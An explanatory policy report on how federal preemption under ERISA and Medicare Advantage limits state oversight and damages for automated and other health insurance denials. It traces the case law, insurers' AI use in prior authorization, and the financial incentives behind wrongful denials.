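# Oversight of Automated Health Insurance Denials When Federal Law Preempts State Remedies

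## Who decides a health insurance claim, and what preemption takes away

Health insurers in the United States pay only for care that the plan covers, and for much of that care they also require a reviewer to agree that the patient needs it. Insurers have used software in that review for years, in some cases to approve routine requests. Software that contributes to refusing or ending coverage is called a denial algorithm, whether it uses fixed rules or machine learning, and even when a person makes the final decision. A patient who thinks a denial is wrong can appeal, and can usually sue if the appeals fail.

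The remedies a patient can win in court depend heavily on where the coverage comes from. For people insured through a private employer, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on private employers' benefit plans, displaces the state law under which they might otherwise claim compensation for an injury or punitive damages. Lawyers call this preemption. Medicare Advantage, in which private plans deliver Medicare benefits under contract with the federal government, has its own preemption clause.

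Federal preemption has limited state regulation of health insurance for half a century, and Congress may now extend preemption to artificial intelligence in general. The Trump administration has asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws. Such a law could nullify state protections for patients whose insurers use AI to review their care, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF.

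### One request, from hospital bed to courtroom

Suppose a 58-year-old woman breaks her hip. After surgery, her doctors want to send her to a skilled nursing facility for three weeks of daily therapy. She works for a large company whose plan is self-insured, meaning the company pays claims from its own money and hires a third-party administrator, often part of a big insurer, to process them.

Before the transfer, someone has to obtain prior authorization, the administrator's agreement that the stay is medically necessary. This is one form of utilization review, an insurer's checks on medical necessity before, during or after care. A reviewer compares the hospital's notes with written criteria. Under the Labor Department's claims regulation, the administrator has 72 hours to answer an urgent request and 15 days, which it can sometimes extend, to answer a non-urgent one.

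The administrator approves ten days. During the stay, it conducts concurrent review, reading the facility's progress notes to judge whether she still needs daily skilled care. On the eighth day, the facility asks for the remaining eleven days. Because the request is urgent and came more than a day before the approval ran out, the administrator has 24 hours to respond. It refuses, saying she can continue her therapy at home.

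She can now file an internal appeal, a request that the plan reconsider its denial. She has 180 days to file, and if her appeal is urgent, the plan must decide it within 72 hours. The person who decides the appeal cannot be the one who issued the denial or that person's subordinate, and must consult a health professional if the denial was based on medical judgment. If the plan upholds the denial, she can ask for external review by an independent body. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 opened external review to everyone with private coverage. She has four months to request it, the reviewer has 45 days to decide (72 hours in urgent cases), and the plan must accept the result.

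Meanwhile her family has to choose between paying the facility themselves and taking her home. That choice largely determines what a court can do for her later. If she stayed and paid, she can sue in federal court under ERISA and recover what the plan should have covered, perhaps with attorney's fees. If she went home, fell and broke the other hip, ERISA as a rule gives her nothing for the second fracture, and she has no nursing bill to reimburse. State law might have compensated her for the injury, but the Supreme Court, in a line of cases that began in 1987, has barred patients like her from bringing those claims.

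If she had been 70 and in a Medicare Advantage plan, the plan would have owed her written notice at least two days before it stopped paying for the stay. She could have gone directly to an outside reviewer working for Medicare if she called by noon of the day before coverage ended. If the plan had refused to authorize the stay in the first place, she could have asked it to reconsider, and if it upheld the refusal, the case would have gone automatically to an independent reviewer. Further appeals go to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and then a federal court. This process has more levels, but the remedy is still payment for the stay.

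### Who regulates what

The way an employer funds its health plan determines how much state law applies, so two people with cards from the same insurer can have quite different legal rights. An employer can buy a policy from a state-licensed insurer, which makes the plan fully insured, or it can pay for the care itself. Many employees have no particular reason to know which their employer does. KFF's *Employer-Sponsored Health Insurance 101* calls the word "insurance" a misnomer for employer coverage. Private plans must meet state and federal requirements wherever each applies (Rosso and Forsberg 2023, *Federal Requirements on Private Health Insurance Plans*).

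| Coverage | People | Who regulates it | What a patient can recover for a wrongful denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-insured employer plan | Roughly 110 million | U.S. Department of Labor; most state insurance law does not apply | The unpaid benefit, and attorney's fees if the judge allows them |
| Fully insured employer plan | Roughly 45 million | State insurance department for the insurer; Department of Labor for the plan | The same as in a self-insured plan, because ERISA displaces the state remedy |
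| Individual policy | 19.2 million on the Marketplaces | State insurance department, above a federal minimum | The benefit and, in many states, compensation for injury or punitive damages through a bad-faith claim |
| Medicare Advantage | 35 million | Federal Medicare agency (CMS); states only license insurers and check their solvency | The benefit, through the Medicare appeals ladder; courts disagree about which state-law damages claims survive |
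| Medicaid managed care | 66 million | State Medicaid agency, by contract and under CMS rules | The care, through a plan appeal and then a state hearing; ERISA does not apply, so damages depend on the state |

The employer figures are estimates. KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) reports that almost 157 million people under 65 have employer coverage and that 71% of covered workers are in self-insured plans (25% at firms with fewer than 200 workers and 85% at larger ones). The split in the table assumes that dependents are in self-insured plans at the same rate as workers. It also counts state and local government employees, whom ERISA does not cover. A teacher in a county's self-insured plan could therefore have the same claim as the woman with the broken hip, but a different law would govern it. ERISA does not cover church employees either. The U.S. Department of Labor's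 *Health Insurance Coverage Bulletin* (2026) gives a higher count, 181.3 million, because it covers people of all ages, including retirees, who had employer coverage at any time in 2024.

The other rows need less adjustment. The Marketplace number, from KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026), is for February and leaves out people who buy policies elsewhere. It was 21.8 million a year earlier, when larger federal subsidies were still in place, and KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026) says enrollment could average 17.5 million by the end of 2026. Medicare Advantage now enrolls 55% of the people eligible for it. *Medicare Advantage in 2026* (Freed, Biniek and colleagues, 2026) found that UnitedHealth Group and Humana hold 46% of that enrollment, so a change in either company's review practice affects millions of older people.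 The Medicaid count, from KFF's *10 Things to Know About Medicaid Managed Care* (2026), dates from July 2024 and is probably too high now, since Health Management Associates' *Medicaid Managed Care Enrollment Declines in Q1 2026* reports that enrollment across 34 states was still falling in March 2026.

Employers are legally responsible for the plans they sponsor, but many do not closely follow how those plans review care. KFF's employer survey asked firms with 200 or more workers whether their largest plan required prior authorization for more services than a year earlier. Seven percent said more, 2% said fewer, 70% said about the same, and 21% did not know. Since a fifth could not answer, it seems unlikely that many large employers could describe the software their plan administrator uses.

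### How widely insurers use AI

The best count of health insurers using AI comes from state regulators. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards, published the answers of 93 companies that sixteen states surveyed between November 2024 and January 2025. The states required answers from insurers with more than $250 million in annual premiums or a large share of a local market. In NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 78 of the 93 (84%) reported using AI or machine learning, and most of those relied on outside vendors for at least some components.

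That 84% covers any use at all, marketing included. The numbers for prior authorization are smaller. Among the 76 companies that sell individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to approve requests, and 29 of those already had it in production. Only nine gave the same answer about denying requests, and four had such a model in production. (The counts do not quite square with each other. Elsewhere in the survey only 18 companies listed prior authorization as an area where they already had AI in production, so it is safer to treat all of these figures as rough.)

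Companies' written comments explain part of the difference between approvals and denials. One company described a model that either approves a request automatically or passes it to a human reviewer, and never denies one. This is clearly better than automatic refusal, but the reviewer can infer that a request did not meet the software's criteria for approval. How much that inference sways reviewers is an empirical question. A company can honestly answer "no" to the question about denials even if its software influences which requests are denied.

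The regulators counted generalized linear models, a long-established statistical technique, as machine learning, which raises the survey's total. They left out scorecards and other software that follows fixed rules, which lowers it, although a fixed rule can refuse a claim as effectively as a neural network can. The companies supplied the answers themselves, and the states agreed not to use them to judge whether any company had complied with the law.

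The states' survey is the most detailed regulatory survey of insurers' AI, and it covered fully insured medical policies and student plans. The bigger gap is that it left out self-insured employer plans that insurers only administer, the most common arrangement in American employer coverage. Medicaid officials also see only part of their own market. Nearly half of the states with Medicaid managed care told KFF in 2025 that they knew of plans using AI in prior authorization, but fewer than a quarter required plans to disclose it.

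### The rule, the remedy and the power to inspect

Federal preemption can remove some parts of state oversight and leave others in place. One part is the rule the insurer must follow, such as the Illinois requirement that a clinical peer, not an algorithm alone, make any denial on medical grounds. Another is the remedy, which is what the patient can win when the insurer breaks the rule. A third is the regulator's power to inspect, such as the Texas insurance commissioner's authority to audit a reviewer's automated systems at any time.

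State rules, state inspectors and state remedies all apply to individual policies. Fully insured employer plans are subject to the state's rules and inspectors, but not its remedies. None of the three applies to self-insured plans. Federal law instead requires a "full and fair" review of each claim, lets members sue for the unpaid benefit, and provides for investigations by the Labor Department. The first two arrangements are useful to compare because one insurer can sell both products in the same state, under largely the same review rules, and face damages only on the individual policies.

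Federal rules that replace state law vary in how directly they address software. Medicare's 2023 rules, as KFF describes them, bar a Medicare Advantage plan from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and they require a health professional to review medical necessity denials. Medicaid rules require "an individual" with suitable expertise to make a managed care plan's denials, but do not mention AI. The Labor Department has not yet said what a "full and fair" review means when software does part of it. The vaguest of these federal rules therefore governs self-insured plans, which have no state rule as a backup.

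Federal law can displace state law in several ways, which tend to remove different parts of it. Express preemption occurs when Congress writes the displacement into a statute. Conflict preemption applies without any such text, when nobody could obey both the state and federal law or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Complete preemption goes further and treats a lawsuit brought under state law as a federal claim from the outset, so the defendant can move it to federal court and the patient can seek only what federal law provides.

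ERISA's express preemption clause displaces state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. It spares state insurance regulation but forbids states to treat a self-insured plan as an insurer, so state rules and inspectors reach insured employer plans but not self-insured ones. Members of both kinds of plan lose state remedies mostly because courts have used conflict and complete preemption to reject state-law suits over denied benefits. Medicare Advantage also has an express preemption clause, which replaces state standards for its plans with federal ones, except on licensing and solvency.

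Broad AI preemption, a federal rule that would bar states from enforcing AI laws across many sectors, could remove different state protections than ERISA does. The administration's proposal would displace state laws aimed at AI but let states keep enforcing general laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. If Congress adopted that approach and it covered state laws on AI in utilization review, someone with an individual policy would lose the state's rule about algorithms, and perhaps the state's power to audit them, but could still bring a bad-faith claim. A worker in a fully insured employer plan has no bad-faith claim because ERISA already preempts it.

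## How the courts closed off state remedies under ERISA

Congress wrote ERISA to reform private pensions, but the act also covered employers' health plans as another fringe benefit (Bogan 2005, *ERISA: State Regulation of Insured Plans After Davila*). It set detailed rules for pensions and almost none for what a health plan had to cover, yet its preemption clause applied to both. For the next thirty years, judges had to decide how much state law still protected people with employer coverage.

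### The four provisions

ERISA's preemption clause, in the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor*, displaces state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans, whether or not they predate ERISA. State law here includes court decisions as well as statutes, so the clause can displace judge-made contract and injury law. Earlier drafts would have displaced state laws only on subjects that the bill itself regulated, such as reporting and the duties of the people who run plans. The conference committee that merged the House and Senate bills widened the clause, as Conison recounts in *ERISA and the Language of Preemption*.

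The saving clause preserves any state law that "regulates insurance, banking, or securities," and the deemer clause keeps states from using that exception to regulate self-insured plans.

Suppose a state requires every health insurance policy to cover sixty days of psychiatric hospital care. The preemption clause would displace this requirement because it relates to employee benefit plans by changing what an employer can buy. But the requirement also regulates insurance, so the saving clause preserves it, and an insurer selling a policy to a small business must include the sixty days. A large company that pays its own claims does not have to provide this coverage, because the deemer clause stops the state from treating the company's plan as an insurer.

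The fourth provision, the civil enforcement section, lists who may sue and for what. A plan member may sue to recover benefits due under the plan, enforce rights under it, or clarify rights to future benefits. A member may also ask for an injunction or "other appropriate equitable relief" against a violation of the act or the plan. If an administrator ignores a request for documents it must provide, a judge can make it pay the member up to $100 a day. The judge may award attorney's fees to either side. The list does not include compensation for an injury or punitive damages. The courts inferred that the list is exclusive, although the text does not make it so.

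### State rules survive, state remedies do not

A Massachusetts law required health insurance policies to cover sixty days of psychiatric care. The state's attorney general sued two insurers that had sold policies without the required mental health benefits, and the insurers argued that the requirement was a health law, not the traditional kind of insurance law that Congress meant to save from preemption. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Massachusetts* (1985). It reasoned that the deemer clause exempts employee plans from state laws regulating "insurance contracts," and that Congress would have had no reason to create this exemption unless the saving clause preserved those laws.

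Massachusetts had never tried to enforce its requirement against self-insured plans, and the justices accepted that their reading left those plans outside state regulation. Five years later, in *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990), the Supreme Court applied the deemer clause directly. A self-insured plan had paid the medical bills of an employee's daughter after a car accident and sought repayment from her settlement with the driver. Pennsylvania law barred such recovery, but the Court held that the plan did not have to obey that law.

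*Pilot Life Insurance Co. v. Dedeaux* (1987) concerned state law on what an insurer owes when it wrongly refuses to pay, rather than on what a policy must cover. Everate Dedeaux injured his back at work in Gulfport, Mississippi, in 1975. His employer had bought disability insurance from Pilot Life, which ended his benefits after two years and then reinstated and ended them several more times. He made no claim under ERISA and sued under Mississippi law for the unpaid benefits, $250,000 for emotional distress and other incidental harm, and $500,000 in punitive damages.

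The Court ruled against him unanimously, for two reasons. First, Mississippi's bad-faith rule did not "regulate insurance" under the saving clause because it had grown out of general contract law. Its precedents included cases against a doctor who broke a promise to attend a birth and a company that paid out the wrong amount of wired money. A state could have avoided this objection by passing a bad-faith statute just for insurers. Second, the Court reasoned that the civil enforcement section was a deliberate compromise between prompt, fair claims handling and the public interest in encouraging employers to set up plans. Letting members add state remedies that Congress had left out would undo that compromise, however a state drafted its law.

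Dedeaux's plan was fully insured, so the ruling took bad-faith claims away from workers whose insurers the states still regulate.

### Corcoran: a medical decision that is also a benefit decision

The insurer in Pilot Life had stopped a man's payments. Within a few years, courts were hearing cases about companies whose decisions determined whether a patient was admitted to a hospital. Florence Corcoran, an employee of South Central Bell, had a high-risk pregnancy in 1989. During her previous pregnancy, the fetus had gone into distress and her obstetrician had delivered the baby by Caesarean section in the 36th week. As her due date approached, he ordered her into the hospital so that he could monitor the fetus around the clock. United HealthCare, which performed utilization review for Bell's self-insured plan, decided that hospital care was unnecessary and authorized ten hours a day of home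 nursing instead. She entered the hospital anyway on October 3 and went home on October 12. On October 25, while no nurse was on duty, the fetus went into distress and died.

The Corcorans sued for wrongful death under Louisiana law. United argued that it had only decided what the plan would pay for. In *Corcoran v. United Healthcare, Inc.* (1992), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit rejected that description in an opinion by Judge King. A patient whose bill is reviewed afterwards has already had the care and risks only money, but most patients who are refused in advance go without the care. Insurers expect this, and it is how advance review saves them money. The court concluded that United was making medical decisions, but that it made them in the course of deciding benefits, and under *Pilot Life* ERISA preempted state claims about benefit decisions.

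The couple had no remedy under federal law either. The plan had paid every covered bill Mrs. Corcoran incurred, and the court held that even a generous reading of "equitable relief" did not include damages for emotional distress. It conceded that its interpretation "leaves a gap in remedies" in a statute meant to protect plan members, and that Congress perhaps could not have foreseen utilization review. The trial judge had pointed out that she could have sued for a ruling on coverage before entering the hospital, or stayed in the hospital, paid the bills and sued to get the money back.

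### What the states tried next

In response, some states passed laws in the 1990s requiring insurers to submit disputed denials to an independent doctor. Texas did this too, and in 1997 it became the first state to let patients sue health maintenance organizations (HMOs, insurers that cover care mainly within their own networks) for malpractice, according to the trade publication PLANSPONSOR. Both Texas measures ended up in court.

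The courts first blocked Texas's independent review requirement. The Fifth Circuit ruled that ERISA preempted it, and in *Corporate Health v. Texas Dep't of Ins.* (2000) Texas asked the court to reconsider. Two years later, in *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran*, the Supreme Court upheld a similar Illinois law by five votes to four, holding that it regulated insurance and did not conflict with ERISA's remedies. Debra Moran had paid about $95,000 for an unconventional shoulder operation that her HMO considered unnecessary while she fought for an outside review, and the reviewing doctor eventually sided with her. The Illinois law let an outside doctor decide whether care was necessary, but patients still had to enforce that decision through ERISA and could recover only the benefit itself.

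The U.S. Supreme Court considered the Texas liability law, which required insurers to use ordinary care in treatment decisions, in *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004). Juan Davila's doctor had prescribed Vioxx for his arthritis, but Aetna refused to pay for it. He took Naprosyn instead, which he said caused a severe reaction that put him in the hospital. Ruby Calad's doctor recommended an extended hospital stay after major surgery, but a CIGNA discharge nurse decided that she did not meet the plan's criteria for more than one day. She went home, developed complications and had to return. Both patients sued under the Texas law for their injuries, not for the cost of the refused care.

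The patients' strongest argument in Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila was that the insurers' duty of care came from Texas law and was independent of ERISA. All nine justices rejected it. The Court asked whether the patient could at some point have sued for the benefit under ERISA, and whether the insurer had broken any legal duty independent of the plan. Davila could have bought the Vioxx and sued for reimbursement. The Texas duty was not independent, because the statute did not require an insurer to cover anything outside the plan. To decide whether Aetna had been careless, a court would first have to decide whether the plan covered Vioxx. The justices added that any state claim that "duplicates, supplements, or supplants" the ERISA remedy is preempted, even if the state law regulates insurance.

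They also held, following a decision issued the same day as *Pilot Life*, that ERISA completely preempted the patients' state claims, so the insurers had been entitled to move the cases from Texas courts to federal court. Both patients declined to rewrite their complaints as ERISA claims, and the judges dismissed the complaints.

Only narrow state remedies survived. A patient can still sue a treating doctor for malpractice, and sometimes the doctor's employer. In the earlier case *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000), the treating physician had also decided what the plan would cover, and the Court treated her decisions as medical. That exception does not cover an administrator that only reviews requests from a doctor it does not employ, as in most prior authorization.

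In a concurrence in *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), joined by Justice Breyer, Justice Ginsburg agreed that precedent required the result but called it unjust. She wrote that the Court had read ERISA's preemption broadly and its remedies narrowly, leaving a "regulatory vacuum" in which patients lost their state remedies and got "very few federal substitutes." She expected Congress or the Court to fix this one day.

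### Why the federal remedy stays small

The U.S. Supreme Court could have made up for the lost state remedies by reading ERISA's own remedies more generously, and it had several chances. In *Massachusetts Mutual v. Russell* (1985), a claims examiner sued the insurer she worked for after her plan took 132 days to process her disability claim. An appeals court thought she could recover damages for the delay. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a suit over a breach of duty to the plan could restore money to the plan but could not compensate her.

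ERISA also allows suits for "other appropriate equitable relief." English and American law once had separate courts of law, which mostly awarded money, and courts of equity, which ordered people to do things or to hand back property. In *Mertens v. Hewitt Associates* (1993), workers at a failed steel company sued the actuary who had advised their pension plan. Five justices decided that "equitable" meant the kinds of relief typical of the old equity courts, such as injunctions and restitution, and excluded compensatory damages. In *Great-West v. Knudson* (2002), the Court applied the same reading against an insurer that wanted a member left quadriplegic by a car accident to repay her medical costs from a settlement. It held that this was an ordinary demand for money and therefore not equitable.

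*CIGNA v. Amara* (2011), in which CIGNA had misled employees about a change to their pensions, slightly reopened the question of compensation under ERISA. Justice Breyer's opinion said that equity courts could order a trustee to pay for losses caused by a breach of duty, a remedy called surcharge. Because *Davila* treats an administrator deciding claims as a fiduciary, someone with a trustee's duties, a patient could in principle seek surcharge too. Several appeals courts allowed such claims, but in 2016 the Supreme Court described that part of *Amara* as unnecessary to its result, and some appeals courts have since retreated. In *Rose v. PSA Airlines* (2023), a mother sued over the death of her 27-year-old son, whose employer's plan had refused to cover a heart transplant. The Fourth Circuit held that ERISA did not allow her to recover compensation for the loss, but it let her try to show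 that the defendants had kept identifiable money they should have spent on his care.

### Why judges defer to the administrator

Even patients who sue only for the denied benefit are often at a disadvantage. In *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989), the Court held that judges should decide benefit disputes afresh unless the plan gives its administrator discretion to interpret the terms or decide eligibility. The ruling favored the employees in that case, but most employers then added language granting that discretion to their plans. Under these plans, the judge asks only whether the denial was reasonable, so an administrator can win even if the judge thinks the denial was wrong.

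The Court adjusted this in *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008). Wanda Glenn had a serious heart condition. Her insurer encouraged her to persuade the Social Security Administration that she could not work, profited when she succeeded, and then decided that she could work. The justices held that an insurer that both decides and pays claims has a conflict of interest, which judges must weigh as one factor. This factor counts for less against an administrator hired by a self-insured employer, because the administrator does not pay the claims. The administrator may still want to please a client that wants lower costs, but that motive is harder to prove.

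Deferential review limits the procedures available to patients. If the only issue is whether the administrator acted reasonably on the information it had, judges see little need to look beyond the claim file. Bogan describes the result as summary adjudication. Patients routinely get no jury, no ordinary discovery (the right to demand an opponent's documents and question its staff under oath) and no chance to cross-examine the reviewer. A patient who suspects that software played a part in a denial needs discovery and cross-examination to find out.

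Bogan saw some remaining options for states. Insurance commissioners could still penalize insurers for unfair claims practices. A judge could treat a violation of the state's bad-faith standards as proof that a denial was arbitrary. States could also forbid insurers to write discretion clauses into their policies, so that judges would again decide claims afresh. Some states have banned these clauses, and the Sixth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits have upheld the bans. The deemer clause exempts self-insured plans from all such bans.

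### The same denial under two laws

The reviewer was wrong to refuse the woman with the broken hip her last eleven days in the nursing facility, so she went home, fell and broke the other hip. In this example, the eleven days would have cost $5,500, she spent $6,000 of her own money on the second fracture, she lost $20,000 in wages, and a jury would put her pain and permanent limp at $150,000. These figures are invented, but the legal treatment of each is real. In one version she bought her own policy in a state that recognizes bad-faith claims, and in the other she has her employer's plan.

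| Item | Own policy, state bad-faith law | Employer plan, ERISA |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven refused days, $5,500 | Generally nothing, since she never had the care; $5,500 if she had stayed and paid | The same |
| Her costs for the second fracture, $6,000 | Recoverable if she proves that the denial caused the fall | Nothing |
| Lost wages, $20,000 | Recoverable on the same proof | Nothing |
| Pain and permanent limp, $150,000 | Recoverable in many states | Nothing |
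| Punitive damages | Possible if the insurer behaved badly enough | Nothing |
| Attorney's fees | Depends on the state; often a share of the award | The judge may award them, but only after some success in the case |
| Who decides | Usually a jury | A judge |
| Evidence | The insurer's documents, sworn testimony, experts | Usually the claim file |
| Test for the denial | Whether the insurer acted unreasonably, without deference to it | Often whether the denial was reasonable, with deference to the administrator |

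She could recover $176,000 under state law, plus any punitive damages, and nothing under ERISA. A lawyer who works for a share of the award has no reason to take the ERISA case.

The state column shows the most she could recover, and she might get much less. In most states an honest mistake is not bad faith. Mississippi courts, for instance, ask whether the insurer had any "reasonably arguable basis" for refusing. Proving that the denial caused the fall could be even harder. King's opinion in *Corcoran* describes two California cases with different outcomes. In *Wickline* (1986), the court placed the responsibility on the doctor who discharged the patient, not on the program that refused more hospital days. In *Wilson* (1990), the court let a family go to trial over a suicide that followed a refusal of further hospital care, and the review company settled.

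Under either law, her insurer would also pay most of the hospital bill for the second hip, and so bear part of the cost of the error. If the plan is self-insured, her employer pays that share instead, and the administrator that made the mistake pays nothing unless its contract provides otherwise.

Her one real chance under ERISA to avoid all this was to ask a federal judge for an injunction while she was still in the facility. She would have had to find a lawyer within days, while recovering from surgery.

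### The case for uniformity

If state remedies applied to a company that wanted one health plan for workers in forty states, juries in each state could judge the same review criteria by different standards, and the company would have to tailor its plan to each state or follow the strictest standard. King reasoned that varying liability rules would raise the price of utilization review, discourage employers from using it, and shrink the funds available for members' care. ERISA does not require employers to offer health plans, so one that finds the legal risk too high can cut benefits or drop them.

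In 1974, Congress expected uniform decisions to help administrators "predict the legality of proposed actions" without consulting each state's laws, according to the House report quoted in *Pilot Life*. Representative Dent, a sponsor, called preemption the act's "crowning achievement." Today the PCMA, the trade association of the companies that manage drug benefits, calls ERISA preemption the cornerstone of employer health coverage, and the American Action Forum, a think tank, wants Congress to clarify the preemption clause to stop states from eroding it further. State law before ERISA allowed consequential and punitive damages, but workers seldom recovered because of jurisdictional and procedural obstacles, according to Flint's *ERISA: Extracontractual Damages Mandated for Benefit Claims Actions*.

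The uniformity argument is persuasive for the content of a plan that covers workers in many states. It is weaker for fully insured plans, which the saving clause already subjects to each state's insurance rules. The argument supports having a single national remedy, but that remedy could include compensation. Compensation would raise costs, and some employers might respond by cutting coverage, though that is a separate objection. In 2001 the House and the Senate each passed a patients' rights bill that would have allowed some damages against health plans, but they never agreed on a common version.

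Congress is also unlikely to have carefully weighed employers' costs against the harm from refusing care in advance when it passed ERISA in 1974, because insurers did not widely adopt that practice until the 1980s.

### How far preemption reaches now

In recent years the courts have dealt mostly with states' attempts to collect data from self-insured plans or regulate the companies that serve them. Vermont required insurers and administrators to send claims records to a state database, which it used to study the cost and quality of care. Liberty Mutual's self-insured plan covered more than 80,000 people, fewer than 200 of them in Vermont, and the company told its administrator not to comply. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016) the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 for the company. The majority held that reporting and record-keeping were central to ERISA and that plans should not have to satisfy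 fifty different reporting laws. States can therefore compel claims data from insurers but not from self-insured plans, which cover most workers with employer coverage. A regulator comparing denial rates before and after an administrator adopts new software would lack data on the largest group of patients.

In *Rutledge v. PCMA* (2020), however, the Supreme Court unanimously held that ERISA did not preempt an Arkansas law regulating pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for health plans. According to the American Medical Association's *U.S. Supreme Court: State law can require PBMs to pay fair amount*, the law required these companies, among other things, to let pharmacies appeal payments below what a drug had cost them and decline to sell at a loss. The appeals court had applied the *Gobeille* test and found the law preempted. State insurance regulators, in NAIC's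 *ERISA Preemption and State PBM Laws*, conclude that ERISA does not displace state regulations that "merely increase costs or alter incentives" for plans. A state may not, however, force a plan to adopt a particular scheme of coverage.

Lower courts have struggled to draw that line. In *PCMA v. Mulready* (2023), the Tenth Circuit held that ERISA preempted parts of an Oklahoma law as applied to self-insured plans. The preempted parts included standards for pharmacy networks, a ban on steering patients to mail-order pharmacies, and a duty to admit any willing pharmacy to a network, according to *Supreme Court action: Good news for employer Rx benefits*, by the consultancy Mercer. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision on June 30, 2025, as the federal government had urged, according to Mealey's *U.S. High Court Won't Review Ruling That ERISA Partly Preempts Oklahoma PBM Law* (2025).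 An appeals court also ruled against a Tennessee law. A lawyer for independent pharmacies told Bloomberg Government, in *State Pharmacy Laws Under Microscope After Appeals Court Rulings*, that Tennessee should have regulated only the pharmacy benefit managers instead of naming ERISA plans in its statute.

Arkansas did better in August 2026, when the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal of a benefit fund's challenge to two parts of the state's pharmacy benefit rules (Mealey's, *7th Circuit Affirms Decision Against Fund That Sought ERISA Preemption Ruling*, 2026). More disputes are coming, and Clason's *PBM State Fights Will Live On After High Court's Petition Denial* lists a suit against Minnesota's law and a Florida demand for drug cost data from self-insured employers. The Florida demand looks much like what Vermont wanted.

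After *Rutledge*, a state might argue that it can regulate the company that reviews claims for a self-insured plan without regulating the plan, because that company is a contractor, like a pharmacy benefit manager. But *Pilot Life* and *Davila* are probably closer precedents for a rule about how the contractor must decide medical necessity, because such a rule concerns which benefits the plan pays.

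Providers have had more success than patients with state-law claims. The Nevada Supreme Court ruled in June 2025 that UnitedHealth had unjustly enriched itself by underpaying emergency doctors. UnitedHealth asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hold that ERISA preempts state laws that make self-insured plans pay out-of-network doctors more. The justices declined to hear the case in December, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Supreme Court Passes on ERISA Case Over Emergency Care Rates* (2025). That refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves the Nevada ruling in place. Emergency doctors in Nevada can therefore use state law to recover money from a company that administers a self-insured plan, but patients injured because the same company refused them care cannot.

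## How insurers behave with and without exposure to damages

An insurer that wrongly refuses care under an ERISA plan usually risks little more than paying for that care later. This probably affects how insurers treat doubtful claims, but the effect is hard to measure. Nobody appears to have compared how often a single health insurer wrongly denies claims from members who could win damages and from members who could not. The closest evidence comes from disability insurers, car insurers and a few counts of lawsuits.

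### What a wrongful denial is worth

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a benefit worth B, and the patient has probability p of challenging the refusal and winning. Under ERISA, an insurer that loses only has to pay the benefit it already owed, so on average it keeps B(1 − p), before legal fees. If B is $10,000 and p is 8%, the insurer expects to gain $9,200. These numbers are illustrative, though few patients do appeal. The expected gain shrinks as p rises, but it reaches zero only if every patient challenges the denial and wins.

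When state law allows damages, the insurer's expected gain from denying a claim falls from B(1 − p) to B(1 − p) − qD, where q is the probability that the patient wins damages and D is the average award. If q is 1% and D is $1 million, expected damages are $10,000, which turns a gain of $9,200 into a loss of $800. The insurer would then do better to pay every such claim, even though few patients would win damages.

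Automation lowers the cost of reviewing a claim. Suppose a nurse's review costs $60 and one review in ten ends in a refusal. Under ERISA, with p still at 8%, the insurer saves on average 9.2% of the value of each claim it reviews, so review pays for itself only on claims above about $650. If software can do the review for $1, the threshold falls to about $11. Cheaper review therefore matters little for the $10,000 nursing stay, which already justified a nurse's review, but a great deal for the blood tests and scans that insurers once paid for without review. Software does not reduce expected damages, however, so an insurer that loses $800 on each wrongful denial before the cost of review loses $860 with the nurse and $801 with the software.

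Some features of ERISA litigation make the insurer's position better than B(1 − p) suggests. DeBofsky (2010), a lawyer who teaches employee benefits law, told senators in *Testimony Before the Committee on Finance* that insurers often pay years late without penalty. He added that judges who overturn a denial routinely send the claim back to the insurer, which can then look for a different reason to refuse it. The limited remedy probably also lowers p, because fewer patients will sue for so little. Roosevelt Forward's *How a 1974 Law Made AI-Powered Insurance Denials All But Impossible* (2025) describes a survey of 2,569 American adults, of whom only 6% would be content to win the treatment and nothing else. People earning $50,000 or less were 13 points less likely than wealthier people to sue without the prospect of damages. The question was hypothetical and came from an advocacy group that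 wants ERISA changed, but the income gap is plausible, since poorer patients can least afford a lawyer.

The formula leaves out several things that restrain insurers. An insurer that treats workers badly may hurt its reputation, and the employers who buy its group coverage can complain or switch. It may also have to pay for the harm it causes, as with the second broken hip, and regulators can fine it.

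When a self-insured plan denies a claim, the employer saves money, not the administrator. If a state remedy applied, the administrator could owe damages for a denial that saved it nothing, unless its contract required the employer to pay them. Damages might therefore deter administrators from denying care more than they deter insurers.

The formula also assumes that the denial is wrong and that the insurer knows it. In practice some denials are correct, and because juries make mistakes, damages high enough to stop wrongful denials will also stop some correct ones. Suppose an insurer rightly refuses a $3,000 claim but faces a 0.5% chance that a jury will award $1 million anyway. It expects to lose $5,000 by refusing, so it pays a claim it does not owe, and its other customers cover the cost through their premiums.

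### The Provident memo

In October 1995, Jeff McCall, a supervisor at the disability insurer Provident, wrote a memo calling the advantages of ERISA "enormous." Under ERISA, he wrote, state law did not apply, there were no jury trials and no compensatory or punitive damages, relief was usually limited to the benefit in question, and judges might defer to the company. Stris's *ERISA Remedies, Welfare Benefits, and Bad Faith* quotes his example of twelve claims that Provident had settled for a total of $7.8 million. McCall estimated that the same claims would have cost between nothing and $500,000 under ERISA.

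According to Consumer Watchdog's *Internal Memo Shows Insurer Tries To Reclassify Cases Under ERISA*, McCall's memo also announced a task force to bring new and existing policies under ERISA. It discussed a possible questionnaire for all claims that would ask, for example, whether an employer sponsored the policy. McCall suggested that he sit on the panel that would hear appeals. He wrote that the company meant to pay valid claims and deny invalid ones, but that "there are gray areas, and ERISA applicability may influence our course of action."

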